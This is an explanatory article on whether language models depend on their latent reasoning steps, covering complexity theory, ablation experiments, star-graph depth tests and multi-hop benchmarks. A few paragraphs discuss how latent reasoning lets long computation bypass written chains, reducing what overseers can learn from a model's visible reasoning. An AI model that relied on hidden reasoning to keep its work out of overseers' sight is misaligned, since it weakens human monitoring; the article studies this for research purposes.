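# Do language models need their latent reasoning steps?

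## What latent steps are and what it means to need them

In latent reasoning, a language model does intermediate work on a problem without writing that work down. An ordinary reasoning model outputs sentences before its answer and takes them back in as input, while a latent-reasoning model does the same with vectors (lists of numbers), so only its answer appears as text. Researchers build such models in the hope that a few vectors can replace many written words. How often they do is disputed, since a model can produce latent steps on every problem and still compute its answer from the prompt alone.

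### From prompt to answer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, at every position in the sequence. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and picks the next token using these probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

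Positions exchange information through attention. At each layer, a position weights itself and the positions before it, and takes in a mixture of what they held one layer below. Within a pass, information only moves up, so layer 3 can't use a result that first appears at layer 9. The model stores the vectors that attention draws on in a KV cache (for keys and values), so that later tokens can attend to earlier positions without recomputing them. According to *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), the cache in an ordinary model saves time but adds no information, because the model could rebuild all of it from the tokens.

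In a puzzle that computer scientists call pointer chasing, the prompt lists arrows between letters in scrambled order, such as B→F, C→E, A→D, D→B, then gives a starting letter and a number of hops, n. Three hops from A lead to D, then B, then F, so the answer is F. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes the task as repeatedly applying an unknown function to a starting point. With the obvious method, each hop depends on the one before it, because the second lookup can't begin until the first has produced D.

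A model can answer the puzzle in a single forward pass. To do so, an early layer would have to retrieve D, a later layer B, and a still later layer F. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports this kind of layer-by-layer lookup in models trained on questions that chain several relations. Interventions on the entity at the second hop had an effect mainly in the second and third layers. A single pass can therefore follow a chain, but the number of layers limits how long the chain can be.

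Alternatively, the model can write D, B and F as tokens before it answers. Each written letter goes back in at the bottom of the stack, so each pass has to do only one lookup. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The person can solve long problems because the board holds the interim results, but it need not show every calculation behind them.

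When a model uses latent steps, it still feeds the result of each step into the next, but it doesn't write the steps out as words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, in which the model's last hidden state becomes the input at the next position, replacing the usual token embedding. In the puzzle, we would like the first latent step to represent D, the second B and the third F, but the mechanism doesn't guarantee this. A vector need not correspond to any one letter, and it could represent several candidates at the same time.

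*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) compares versions of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, that answer in each of these ways. GSM8k-Aug consists of grade-school arithmetic problems. ProsQA is closer to the pointer puzzle, because the model must follow "is a" links between made-up categories, with many branches that lead nowhere. CODI is another method of training latent steps, and both latent models take six latent steps. The token counts include these steps.

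| How the model answers | GSM8k-Aug accuracy | Tokens | ProsQA accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 16.8% | 3.2 | 76.0% | 9.5 |
| After a written chain | 41.6% | 31.0 | 74.2% | 51.6 |
| After latent steps (Coconut) | 33.1% | 9.2 | 98.0% | 15.5 |
| After latent steps (CODI) | 42.2% | 12.3 | 81.6% | 18.2 |

Coconut's 22-point lead over the direct answer on ProsQA may come from its training rather than its latent steps. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on the same task, then skipped the latent steps at test time. Accuracy went from 98.0% to 97.8%. The models in the table differ in their training as well as in how they answer. Coconut's training includes worked solutions that are missing from the direct-answer model's training, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the advantage on ProsQA to that training.

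### Two routes

The reason a model can do without its latent steps lies in attention. The answer comes after the prompt and after the latent steps, and it can normally attend to both. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, express this as a causal model. Leaving out the terms for randomness, with x for the prompt, hₜ for the latent step at time t and y for the answer, it reads:

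hₜ = fₜ(h₁, …, hₜ₋₁, x)

y = g(h₁, …, h_T, x)

The x in the second line is the direct route. Training could produce a function g that doesn't use any h and follows the arrows from A to F in the layers above the answer position. It could also produce one that doesn't use x and reads F off the last latent step, or one that combines the two.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a three-layer CODI model on a task with three numbers. Working modulo 50, the model must multiply the first two and add 1, then multiply the result by the third and add 1. They found that the intermediate result reached the answer position through the latent steps, while the third number came directly from the prompt. When they blocked the answer position from attending to any of the six latent steps or the markers around them, accuracy on problems the model had previously solved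 fell from 100% to 3.8%.

The first line of the causal model also includes x, the prompt, because every latent step can attend to it. The third step might therefore contain F because it extended the work of the second, or because it computed F from the arrows in its own single pass. If it did the latter, the answer would depend on a latent step even though the model had not worked through a sequence of steps.

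### Four different claims

Saying that a model "uses" its latent steps can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that a latent step contains an intermediate value. An observer can recover the value from the vector, e.g. by training a simple classifier that outputs B when given the second latent step of the puzzle. Recovering the value shows a correlation, but Kshirsagar (2026) notes in *The Weight of Silence* that information can be present in a model's computation without any later computation using it.

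A latent step influences the answer if changing that step alone changes the output. To test this in the puzzle, an experimenter could replace the second latent step with the one from a run whose chain had reached C instead of B. If the answer moves from F to E, where C points, the step influences the answer in the expected way. In Liang and Pan's model, all six latent steps contained the intermediate result in readable form, but their influence on the answer differed greatly. When the researchers swapped in the hidden state from a problem with a different intermediate result, the answer switched to match it in 80.1% of cases at the first latent step, but in only 0.5% at the fifth.

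A trained model needs its latent steps if it loses accuracy when they are removed or carry no information. Latent steps can influence the answer without being necessary. For example, a model might be able to reach the answer either with or without them, so that a misleading step makes the answer wrong but removing the step does no harm.

Latent steps are necessary for a task if no model of a given size and depth can do the task without extra sequential steps, however it is trained. They are almost certainly not necessary for a 12-layer model to follow three hops, even if some particular 12-layer model fails without them. They might be necessary for several thousand hops, but the length of the obvious method proves little by itself. A model could first compute every two-hop jump in parallel (A to B, D to F) and then chain the jumps, which halves the number of sequential lookups that remain.

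The properties of a task can, however, show that a model needs its latent steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach on it. If a model scores above the ceiling, erasing its reasoning must lower its score by at least the difference, however it was trained. With a ceiling of 20% and a score of 95%, the loss is at least 75 percentage points. For most tasks of practical interest, including grade-school arithmetic, nobody knows the ceiling, so researchers have to measure the loss directly.

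### The accuracy drop and its limits

The usual measure is a subtraction:

accuracy drop = accuracy with the model's own latent steps − accuracy with uninformative replacements

He et al. use the same quantity for written chains, calling it the "load-bearing gap", and count a replacement as erasing the chain only if it does not depend on what the chain contained. Possible ways to erase latent steps include deleting them and replacing them with vectors of zeros, random noise or a single fixed vector. Latent steps from a different problem are a poor replacement because they can mislead the model, and so test whether the steps influence the answer rather than whether the model needs them.

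Deleting the latent steps from Aswal and colleagues' Coconut model lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on ProsQA, a logic benchmark, and by 28.0 points on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, where it fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. These drops alone are not enough to conclude that the latent steps do nothing on ProsQA or that they carry out the reasoning on GSM8K.

A drop of zero shows that the model can manage without the steps, but they may still have contributed to the answer when present. Aswal and colleagues stress that language models often contain several circuits for the same job, so that one takes over when another fails. In Liang and Pan's model, for example, replacing the fifth latent step had almost no effect while the other steps were intact, yet the model still solved 47% of the problems when that step was the only latent position it could attend to. A zero may also reflect an easy test. If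 a model's layers can solve three-hop puzzles in one pass, deleting its latent steps on those puzzles doesn't show whether it needs them for thirty hops. Accuracy can also rise when the steps are removed. One Coconut variant, whose training mixed its stages at random, improved from 30.8% to 39.1% on GSM8K when Aswal and colleagues removed its latent steps. This suggests that an average near zero could combine problems where the steps help with others where they hurt.

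Replacing latent steps can cause a large drop in performance for reasons other than the loss of their content. The simplest is that the replacement itself breaks the model. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, to choose chess moves after latent steps and measured how often its moves were legal. Replacing the latent steps with random noise of matching magnitude, or with one fixed vector for every board, left the rate unchanged. Replacing them with exact zeros cut it from 48% to 1%, and from 61% to 9% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. Someone who tried only zeros would have concluded that the content of the latent steps was vital, but the noise and the fixed vector also removed that content without lowering the rate.

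Deleting latent steps also removes positions at which the model can compute in parallel. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model with learned placeholder tokens instead of fed-back vectors, so that no hidden state passed from one step to the next as input. Removing the placeholders still lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 26.4% to 21.4%. Training may also not have prepared a model to answer without its latent steps. With them deleted, Coconut scored 7.7% on GSM8K, less than half the 16.8% that Dilgren and Wiegreffe report for a GPT-2 small trained to answer immediately. The figures come from separate training runs, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that part of the 28-point drop reflects a lack of practice at answering directly, rather than the loss of work that only latent steps could do.

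Finally, even when a model does depend on its latent steps, we may not know what in them it depends on. *CALR* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, requires both that the answer rely on the latent states and that those states carry valid reasoning from question to answer. In the puzzle, a model might compute F from the arrows during its first latent step and then copy it through the remaining steps. Deleting the steps would ruin its accuracy, even though it never followed the chain one hop at a time.

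### What depends on the answer

Whether a model needs its latent steps matters most immediately for compute. A latent step takes a full forward pass, as a written token does, so latent reasoning saves compute only by using fewer steps. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Latent Space* that most words in a written chain serve grammar and continuity and contribute little to the solution. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that about half of the reasoning tokens, across its models and datasets, came after the predicted answer had stopped changing. Latent steps could reduce this wasted compute, but not if the model doesn't need them. Unneeded steps also slow down training, because Coconut must compute latent steps one after another.

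This matters more for capability because latent steps are supposed to let a model carry out longer sequences of dependent operations than its layers allow. If the answer takes the direct route, the model has only the serial depth of a single pass, and adding latent steps will not help it follow a longer chain of arrows.

Whether a model needs its latent steps also affects how much people can learn about what it is doing by reading its written reasoning. That text is an imperfect guide at best, as the whiteboard comparison implies. But in a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a sufficiently long sequential computation has to pass through the written tokens, because there is no other way back from the upper layers to the lower ones (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*).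 Latent steps provide another way back, so a long computation no longer has to pass through the text.

People now raise this concern about the largest commercial models. According to The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model also means that it will reveal less of its "thinking". Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the accounts of Astra's architecture as rumours. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) quote him in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, which proposes that developers track and report how much unwritten sequential computation their models permit. Depth in this sense is a property of the design, so a model whose answers bypass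 its latent steps would score high and still do no more sequential work on its answers than one pass allows.

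## How many sequential steps one pass can carry out in theory

Information only moves up through the layers, so a single forward pass through a model with L layers can carry out at most L layers of computation in sequence. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because the model processes the extra positions in parallel. Theorists treat the pass as a circuit to work out which problems it can solve within the limit.

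### A pass as a shallow circuit

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that each take in bits and output one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates along the longest path from input to output. The gates here are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Gates may take in any number of bits. The class TC⁰ consists of the problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input length n grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

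This limit still allows a good deal of arithmetic. Majority gates let a circuit count within a single level, and He and colleagues list adding n numbers, multiplication, division and sorting among the problems in TC⁰. A transformer layer needs little beyond this kind of arithmetic. Attention multiplies vectors to get weights, adds up the weighted contributions of earlier positions and divides by the sum of the weights. A small network then transforms each position separately. A layer therefore takes a fixed number of gate levels, c, and a pass through L layers takes about cL, however long the prompt is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass of any fixed transformer lies in TC⁰.

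Their proof assumes that the model stores each number with roughly log n bits (twenty bits are enough to count to a million). With that precision, an average over all n positions is accurate enough to count with. If the precision stays fixed while the prompt grows, the average becomes too coarse, and a pass can compute only functions in AC⁰, the smaller class without majority gates. Parity, i.e. whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, is easy in TC⁰ but provably impossible in AC⁰. So a claim that a single pass cannot do some task needs to state the precision it assumes. Most work in this area assumes log n bits.

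### Tracking permutations

The standard candidate for a task outside TC⁰ is to take a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges five cups in a row, and find the single rearrangement equivalent to the whole list. This is called the word problem. The 120 possible rearrangements of five cups form the group S5, and the 60 that amount to an even number of swaps form the group A5. As in pointer chasing, the work looks sequential because each instruction applies to the arrangement left by the previous one.

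But a task can look sequential without needing many sequential steps. If each instruction instead turned a 60-position dial by some number of places, the order wouldn't matter, and a circuit could add up all the turns at once. TC⁰ circuits can also solve the word problem of any solvable group, which is, roughly, a group built up from commutative ones like the dial's. S5 and A5 are not solvable. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that their word problems are as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose gates take two inputs and whose depth may grow with log n. TC⁰ circuits for A5's word problem would therefore give TC⁰ circuits for everything in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

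Theorists conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. The claim that no fixed-depth transformer can track A5 or S5 at every length depends on this conjecture. So do the accuracy limits that He and colleagues give for the two groups, which require a slightly stronger version in which shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length. The placement of a pass in TC⁰, the parity result for AC⁰ and the three general theorems in He and colleagues' paper don't depend on the conjecture.

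The conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ was still open on 18 November 2026, when Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, called it standard. But complexity theory is moving quickly. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about circuits that add and multiply numbers (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). That result does not settle whether TC⁰ equals NC¹. The two companies had also recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which shows that a widely accepted conjecture can be false. If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, some constant-depth circuit would track A5 at every length, though it might be impractically large and training might never find it.

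### Shortcuts through parallel work

The obvious way to solve a word problem is to keep track of the current arrangement and update it after each instruction. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that each new state must then be in a higher layer than the last, until the model runs out of layers. If each layer handled one instruction, a 12-layer model could follow twelve instructions.

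The model could do far better by combining permutations in pairs. Their order matters but their grouping doesn't, so it can combine 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6, and 7 with 8 at the same time. The second round combines the four results into two, and the third combines those into the answer. Eight permutations take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and n take log₂ n, rounded up. At one round per layer, twelve layers would cover 4,096 permutations. The number of rounds still grows with n, so this method doesn't put the problem in TC⁰, but it grows so slowly that short problems fall well within the limit set by the number of layers.

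The same trick works for hops, where it is called pointer doubling. Suppose the arrows are A→D, D→B and B→F, and the model has to find where three hops from A lead. In the first round it takes one hop from A to D and, at the same time, joins neighbouring arrows into two-hop jumps, including one from D to F. In the second round it takes that jump and reaches F. Further rounds would produce jumps of four hops, then eight, and so on. Six hops, made up of a two-hop jump and a four-hop jump, take three rounds.

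A 12-layer model therefore has more layers than it needs to follow three to six hops, so problems of this size don't force it to take latent steps. Following the arrows one at a time would take only three to six lookups. Even if each lookup or join used two layers, doubling would finish six hops in six layers.

Doubling requires more of a model than following arrows. The model has to join arrows that turn out to be irrelevant and store the results somewhere. A position can attend only backwards, so the position of an early arrow can't access later arrows in the list. The model would have to build its jumps at positions after the list.

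Even when a shortcut exists, training may not find it. Mozer and colleagues cite proofs that a model with a number of layers proportional to log n can recognise any regular language, which includes solving these word problems, and can also solve graph connectivity problems. They add that the proofs show only that such models exist, not that training can produce them.

### Counting layers across latent steps

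Latent steps lengthen the path from prompt to answer. In Coconut, K passes produce K latent vectors, the first from the prompt alone, and one more pass produces the answer. The longest path therefore runs through

(K + 1) × L layers.

For the 12-layer GPT-2 that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained with six latent steps, this comes to 84 layers in sequence. Written tokens lengthen the path in the same way. When trained to write out its reasoning, the model produced 31 tokens on a typical arithmetic problem, which allows about 372 layers in sequence. Each extra answer token adds another L. Both numbers are upper limits, and the first token of the answer still gets only 12 layers on the direct route.

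If K stays the same as the inputs get longer, then (K + 1)L is still a constant, and the model is still in TC⁰. He and colleagues prove this for any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times. Each run is a circuit of constant depth, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits adds their depths, so the total depth is also constant. The argument applies whether each run passes a word or a vector to the next. Going from 12 layers to 84 could help a lot on problems of a given length, but it doesn't change which problems the model can solve at every length.

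Filler tokens, such as a hundred dots output before the answer, don't lengthen the path. Each dot goes back in as the same embedding, whatever the model has just computed, so no result returns to the first layer. Information can reach a later position only through attention, which also moves it up one layer. A hundred dots give the model a hundred more positions to work at in parallel, for instance to store doubled arrows, but the longest path still has L layers. In He and colleagues' terms, the dots add width but not depth, and they can replace a chain of thought only on tasks that a shallow circuit can solve. The placeholder model that Aswal and colleagues used as a control had the extra width but not the extra depth.

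### How fast the number of steps must grow

To solve problems outside TC⁰, then, a model has to take more steps on longer inputs, and how many more depends on whether the steps are written or latent. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) analyses both with computation graphs, where each node computes a value from the nodes that feed into it. A written token holds the value of one node, so a model that writes its reasoning goes through the graph node by node. A wide enough latent vector can hold the values of many nodes, so the model can compute all the nodes at the same depth together, and the number of steps it needs is proportional to the depth of the graph. For example, combining eight permutations in pairs takes seven products, and so about seven written steps, but a model using latent vectors can compute those products in three rounds.

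Their main result concerns models that take a number of steps proportional to log n. With latent steps, such models can solve exactly the problems in TC¹, the class of problems solvable by majority-gate circuits whose depth may grow with log n. With written steps, they remain in TC⁰, even though the passes run one after another, because very few chains of that length are possible. With a vocabulary of two words there are only n different chains of log₂ n words, and with any fixed vocabulary the number is a fixed power of n. A circuit can therefore test all the chains in parallel. It checks whether each word in a chain is the one the model would have written next, which takes a single pass per word, and keeps the chain that passes every check. Latent vectors can take too many different values for such a search.

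The result has limited bearing on real models because it lets the vectors widen as a power of the input length and allows a different model for each length. The advantage of latent steps also depends on TC⁰ being smaller than TC¹, which is unproved too, but would follow if TC⁰ differs from NC¹. A model that takes six latent steps on every problem gets none of this advantage, because the number of steps has to grow with the input length.

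Xu and Sato used looped models (which run the same layers repeatedly) in their experiments because they found Coconut harder to train. On lists of 64 permutations, a looped model did no better than chance after four loops but scored 100% after six. Written chains failed with 16 steps and reached 100% with 32. On arithmetic expressions, four loops scored 99.4%, against 82.5% for 64 written steps. Written chains did better on edit distance (finding the least editing needed to turn one string into another), where 64 steps scored 94.8% and eight loops scored 90.7%. A loop recomputes every position, so it takes more arithmetic than a written token.

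Written steps have the advantage that they can be random. A model that samples its words at random can write down random choices and continue from them, so it can run algorithms that estimate a quantity by repeated sampling, such as the number of ways to satisfy a logical formula. Xu and Sato define latent steps as deterministic. Under the unproved assumption that randomness helps with counting problems of this kind, they show that written chains can produce estimates that latent steps cannot, even with a number of steps that grows as a power of n. The result depends on that definition, and a designer could give a latent model random numbers.

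### The ceiling of a task

Complexity classes concern whether a circuit gets every input right, whereas experiments measure average accuracy. He et al. connect the two through a task's ceiling, the best accuracy a circuit of fixed depth can reach. Their definition limits the circuit's depth to d. It also limits its size to nˢ, because a large enough circuit could store all the answers for any single input length n.

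A task is *inherently serial* if no shallow circuit gets every input right. This alone doesn't prevent high scores, as the failures might be very rare. A task is *average-case serial* if its ceiling stays below 100% by some fixed margin as the inputs grow, and *maximally serial* if its ceiling sinks to the level of guessing. Word problems provide an example of each, if the conjecture holds:

| Word problem | Ceiling on long inputs | Degree |
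|---|---|---|
| Turns of a 60-position dial | 1 | Not serial |
| A5, where almost every input has at most three instructions that move anything | Approaches 1 | Inherently serial only |
| S5, random instructions | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| A5, random instructions | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

For S5, the ceiling on accuracy is twice the guessing rate of 1/120. A circuit can count the instructions that amount to an odd number of swaps, which tells it which half of the 120 rearrangements contains the answer, and then guess among those 60. A5 has no such shortcut. The proof adds a random rearrangement after each instruction and undoes it before the next, which turns any problem into a random-looking one whose answer reveals the original answer. If a circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random problems, it could be run on many randomized versions of a single problem, and the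 pattern of its answers would identify the correct one. This would give a TC⁰ circuit for A5, which the conjecture rules out.

Under He and colleagues' Necessity theorem, a model's accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling for shallow circuits if an experimenter replaces its chain of thought with anything that doesn't depend on the chain's content. The model may have spent thousands of passes writing the chain, but the replacement discards their results. This leaves only the prompt, a replacement that a shallow circuit could have written, and one last pass to produce the answer, which together make up a shallow circuit.

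The Depth theorem concerns what could have written the chain. Suppose that a shallow circuit produces imitation chains, and that their distribution differs from that of the real ones by η, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Substituting the imitations changes the model's accuracy by at most η. But this substitution also erases the real chain, so by the Necessity theorem the accuracy that remains is no higher than the ceiling. It follows that

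η ≥ accuracy − ceiling.

With the earlier figures of 95% accuracy and a 20% ceiling, every shallow imitation of the model's chains differs from them by at least 0.75. He and colleagues conclude that training cannot shorten a model's reasoning on a serial task to a few tokens or latent steps.

According to the Locality theorem, a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the prompt and the finished chain as accurately as the model does, because the model's last pass is such a circuit. Any work that a shallow circuit cannot do must therefore be complete by the time the chain ends.

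He and colleagues extend the Necessity and Depth theorems to latent steps, but the extension is of little use for a model like Coconut. If the model takes six latent steps regardless of the problem's length, it is still a shallow circuit. Its accuracy on a maximally serial task then falls to chance as the inputs grow, whether or not the steps are erased, so the theorems do not guarantee that erasing them lowers accuracy. They can guarantee that a model needs its latent steps only if it takes more of them on longer inputs and scores above the ceiling.

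### What models did without their chains

He and colleagues tested the theorems on two-, four- and eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on word problems. Some learned to write the running product after each instruction. On A5 these models scored 100% at every length up to 128. With filler, random tokens or a fixed template in place of the chain, they scored between 1.48% and 1.88%, where guessing would score 1.67%. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the models scored 71% to 80% with their chains and still less than 2% without them.

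Other models had to answer in one pass. They were trained with the correct running product as a target at every position, so a weak training signal could not explain a failure. On A5, two-layer models reliably tracked about the first 8 instructions, four-layer models about 30 and eight-layer models about 110. If each layer had handled one instruction, the figures would have been 2, 4 and 8, so the models must have combined several instructions at once. If each layer had done one round of combining pairs, the figures would have been 4, 16 and 256. The longest inputs in this comparison had 128 instructions, which may have limited the eight-layer result.

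Something besides depth also limited these models. The group A4 × Z5 also has 60 elements, but it is solvable, so its ceiling is 100%. One-pass models scored only 25% on it at length 128, working out the part of the answer that depends on counts and guessing among the four remaining possibilities. Training also failed when He and colleagues asked four-layer models to write only every second running product. Accuracy stayed at the guessing rate, even though models of the same depth could track about 30 instructions without any chain. Xu and Sato's models solved lists of 64 permutations with 32 written steps, which suggests that the failure came from training rather than the number of steps.

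Parity is a clear example of a task that doesn't require steps but that some models need steps to solve. Four-layer models that had learned to write a chain fell to 50% accuracy, the guessing rate, when the researchers erased the chain. Four-layer models trained to answer in one pass, again with a target at every position, solved the task in 15 of 18 runs.

The same caution applies to larger models. He and colleagues gave four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the A5 problem in words, describing the permutations as rotations of an object. With a chain of up to 2,048 tokens, the largest model solved 62% of problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. Without a chain, or with filler in its place, no model scored above 3% at any length. But four rotations take only two rounds to combine, and the models did just as badly without a chain on the dial and on A4 × Z5, where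 the ceiling is 100%. Lee found the same failure with only two permutations. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 3 of 100 such problems without visible reasoning and 96 of 100 when it wrote out steps. A limit on depth can hardly explain a failure to combine two permutations and, as Lee notes, a bound for arbitrarily long inputs does not establish why a model makes errors on short ones.

The ceiling is unknown for ordinary mathematics. He and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on such problems, replacing each model's reasoning with filler and forcing it to answer at once. Accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.60 across the four models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Qwen3-32B also took AIME, a harder contest for American high-school students, and its accuracy fell by 0.69 on the 2025 problems and 0.82 on the 2024 problems. These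 models need their written chains when forced to answer this way. The losses don't show that the problems are serial, because a different model of the same depth might solve more of them in one pass.

He and colleagues also tried shuffling the chain instead of erasing it. Shuffling its sentences changed accuracy by at most 0.045, but shuffling its individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as erasing the chain did. However, they prove that two models can write identical chains, yet one loses no accuracy after a shuffle while the other loses nearly all of it. A drop after shuffling may therefore reflect only how the last pass reads the chain, whereas a drop after erasure shows that the model needed the chain's content.

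Models can fail to use even the reasoning they write out. He and colleagues also evaluated 22 Qwen3 checkpoints produced by further reinforcement learning on mathematics. In three of them, accuracy was the same no matter what replaced the written reasoning.

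## How many steps language models carry out in one pass in practice

The number of layers in a model limits how many sequential steps it can take in one pass, but how many it actually takes depends on training. A 32-layer model has room for a dozen or more dependent lookups, and it could follow far longer chains by doubling the number of links it covers each time. In practice, it may manage only three lookups. To measure this, researchers need a task with a known number of steps and no clues that let the model skip any.

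### The star-graph task

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested models on star graphs, in which several branches of equal length spread out from a central node. The prompt lists the links between nodes in random order, then names the centre and the node at the tip of one branch. The model has to name the first node on the way from the centre to that tip. Suppose the branches are A–D–B–F and A–C–G–E. The prompt might list the links as B–F, A–C, G–E, A–D, C–G, D–B. If it then gives A as the centre and F as the tip, the answer is D.

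The links around the centre don't help the model choose between C and D, because both touch A and start branches of the same length, and the labels are random. A model that has only learned to name a neighbour of the centre will be right half the time here, and one time in ten if there are ten branches. To do better, it has to connect the tip with the centre, most simply by tracing F back to B and B back to D. A rule of thumb scores no better than guessing on a star graph, whereas in many planning problems it scores well above chance.

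Xu and colleagues count one step for each node on the branch, so this is a three-step problem, although only two links separate F from D. They left out two-node branches, where the answer is the node next to the tip. They asked for only the first node on the path, because a model that has picked the right branch can easily find the rest.

### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch and fine-tuned larger models (i.e. trained them further) on the task. Each training run used problems of a single length, with only the correct first node as a target. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so they prompted it with its hidden reasoning switched off. The results date from April 2026:

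| Model | Method | Most steps above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted without examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted with examples | 7 |

A model gets credit for a length if it clearly beats guessing with at least one number of branches, so a length in the last column doesn't mean the model reliably solves problems that long. Qwen3-32B solved nearly all five-step problems with four or five branches, but did no better than guessing with two, three or ten. On six-step problems, GPT-5.4 with examples scored 36% to 76% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, depending on the number of branches.

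The small transformer still failed at four steps when given 16 or 32 layers. During training, the model first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or memorised the training graphs. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in discovering the procedure. A model that traces a four-step branch halfway back still can't tell which neighbour of the centre to name. Its answers are no better than before, so training on answers alone does little to reinforce this partial progress.

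Models could carry out longer versions of the procedure than they could discover. No model fine-tuned directly on problems with six, seven or eight steps did better than guessing, but models fine-tuned on five-step problems did better than guessing on problems with up to eight. On the longer problems, models that answered wrongly often chose a node on the correct branch but too far from the centre, as if they had traced back from the tip and stopped too soon. For Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of errors were of this kind.

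Models also solved longer problems when they were taught the procedure. The researchers trained the small transformer to write out its trace, then gradually removed the written steps. With two branches, it then solved six-step problems perfectly in one pass, twice the length it had managed without this teaching. Models that kept the written trace needed only 20 training updates to learn to solve twenty-step problems.

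A mixture of easy and hard problems can have a similar effect. Saparov and colleagues (2025, discussed by Xu and colleagues) included short searches when they trained small transformers, and the models learned to carry out at least 15 steps in one pass with near-perfect accuracy. Each extra step repeats the same operation, so a model that can do two steps needs only a small change to do three. The one-pass models trained by He and colleagues, which tracked far more instructions than they had layers, may have benefited in the same way, since their training included a target at every position.

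The limits of three to five steps therefore come from training models on final answers to problems of one fixed length, not from the architecture. Even these limits might rise with more data, since Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 examples. GPT-5.4 reached seven steps when prompted with examples, and Xu and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound on what fine-tuning would achieve.

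This complicates comparisons between models with and without latent steps. If an eight-layer model fails on four-step star graphs and one with latent steps succeeds, the latent steps may have made the procedure easier to learn without adding depth that the task requires. In that case, the second model might need its latent steps even though the task can be done without them.

Large models have also done badly on tasks that need very little depth. In September 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reported a test in which models had to add up the values for a set of keys without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 (about 670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not reach 80% accuracy with more than six keys. A shallow circuit can add any number of values in parallel, so a shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the failures.

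### Multi-hop questions for GPT-6 Astra

Newer models do better on related tests. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, a post from September 2026, compares two OpenAI models on 24 questions that chain together remembered facts. The models had to answer at once, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens on any sample. One question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a capital city's airport is named, and the versions differ in how they identify the city:

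| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The post puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when one or more of the facts are somewhat rare, and Sol's at two or three. These are rough figures from an informal test with 20 to 50 samples per question. Hops also vary in difficulty. Astra's score fell 8 points when it had to work out the river, and another 42 when it had to recall where Einstein was born.

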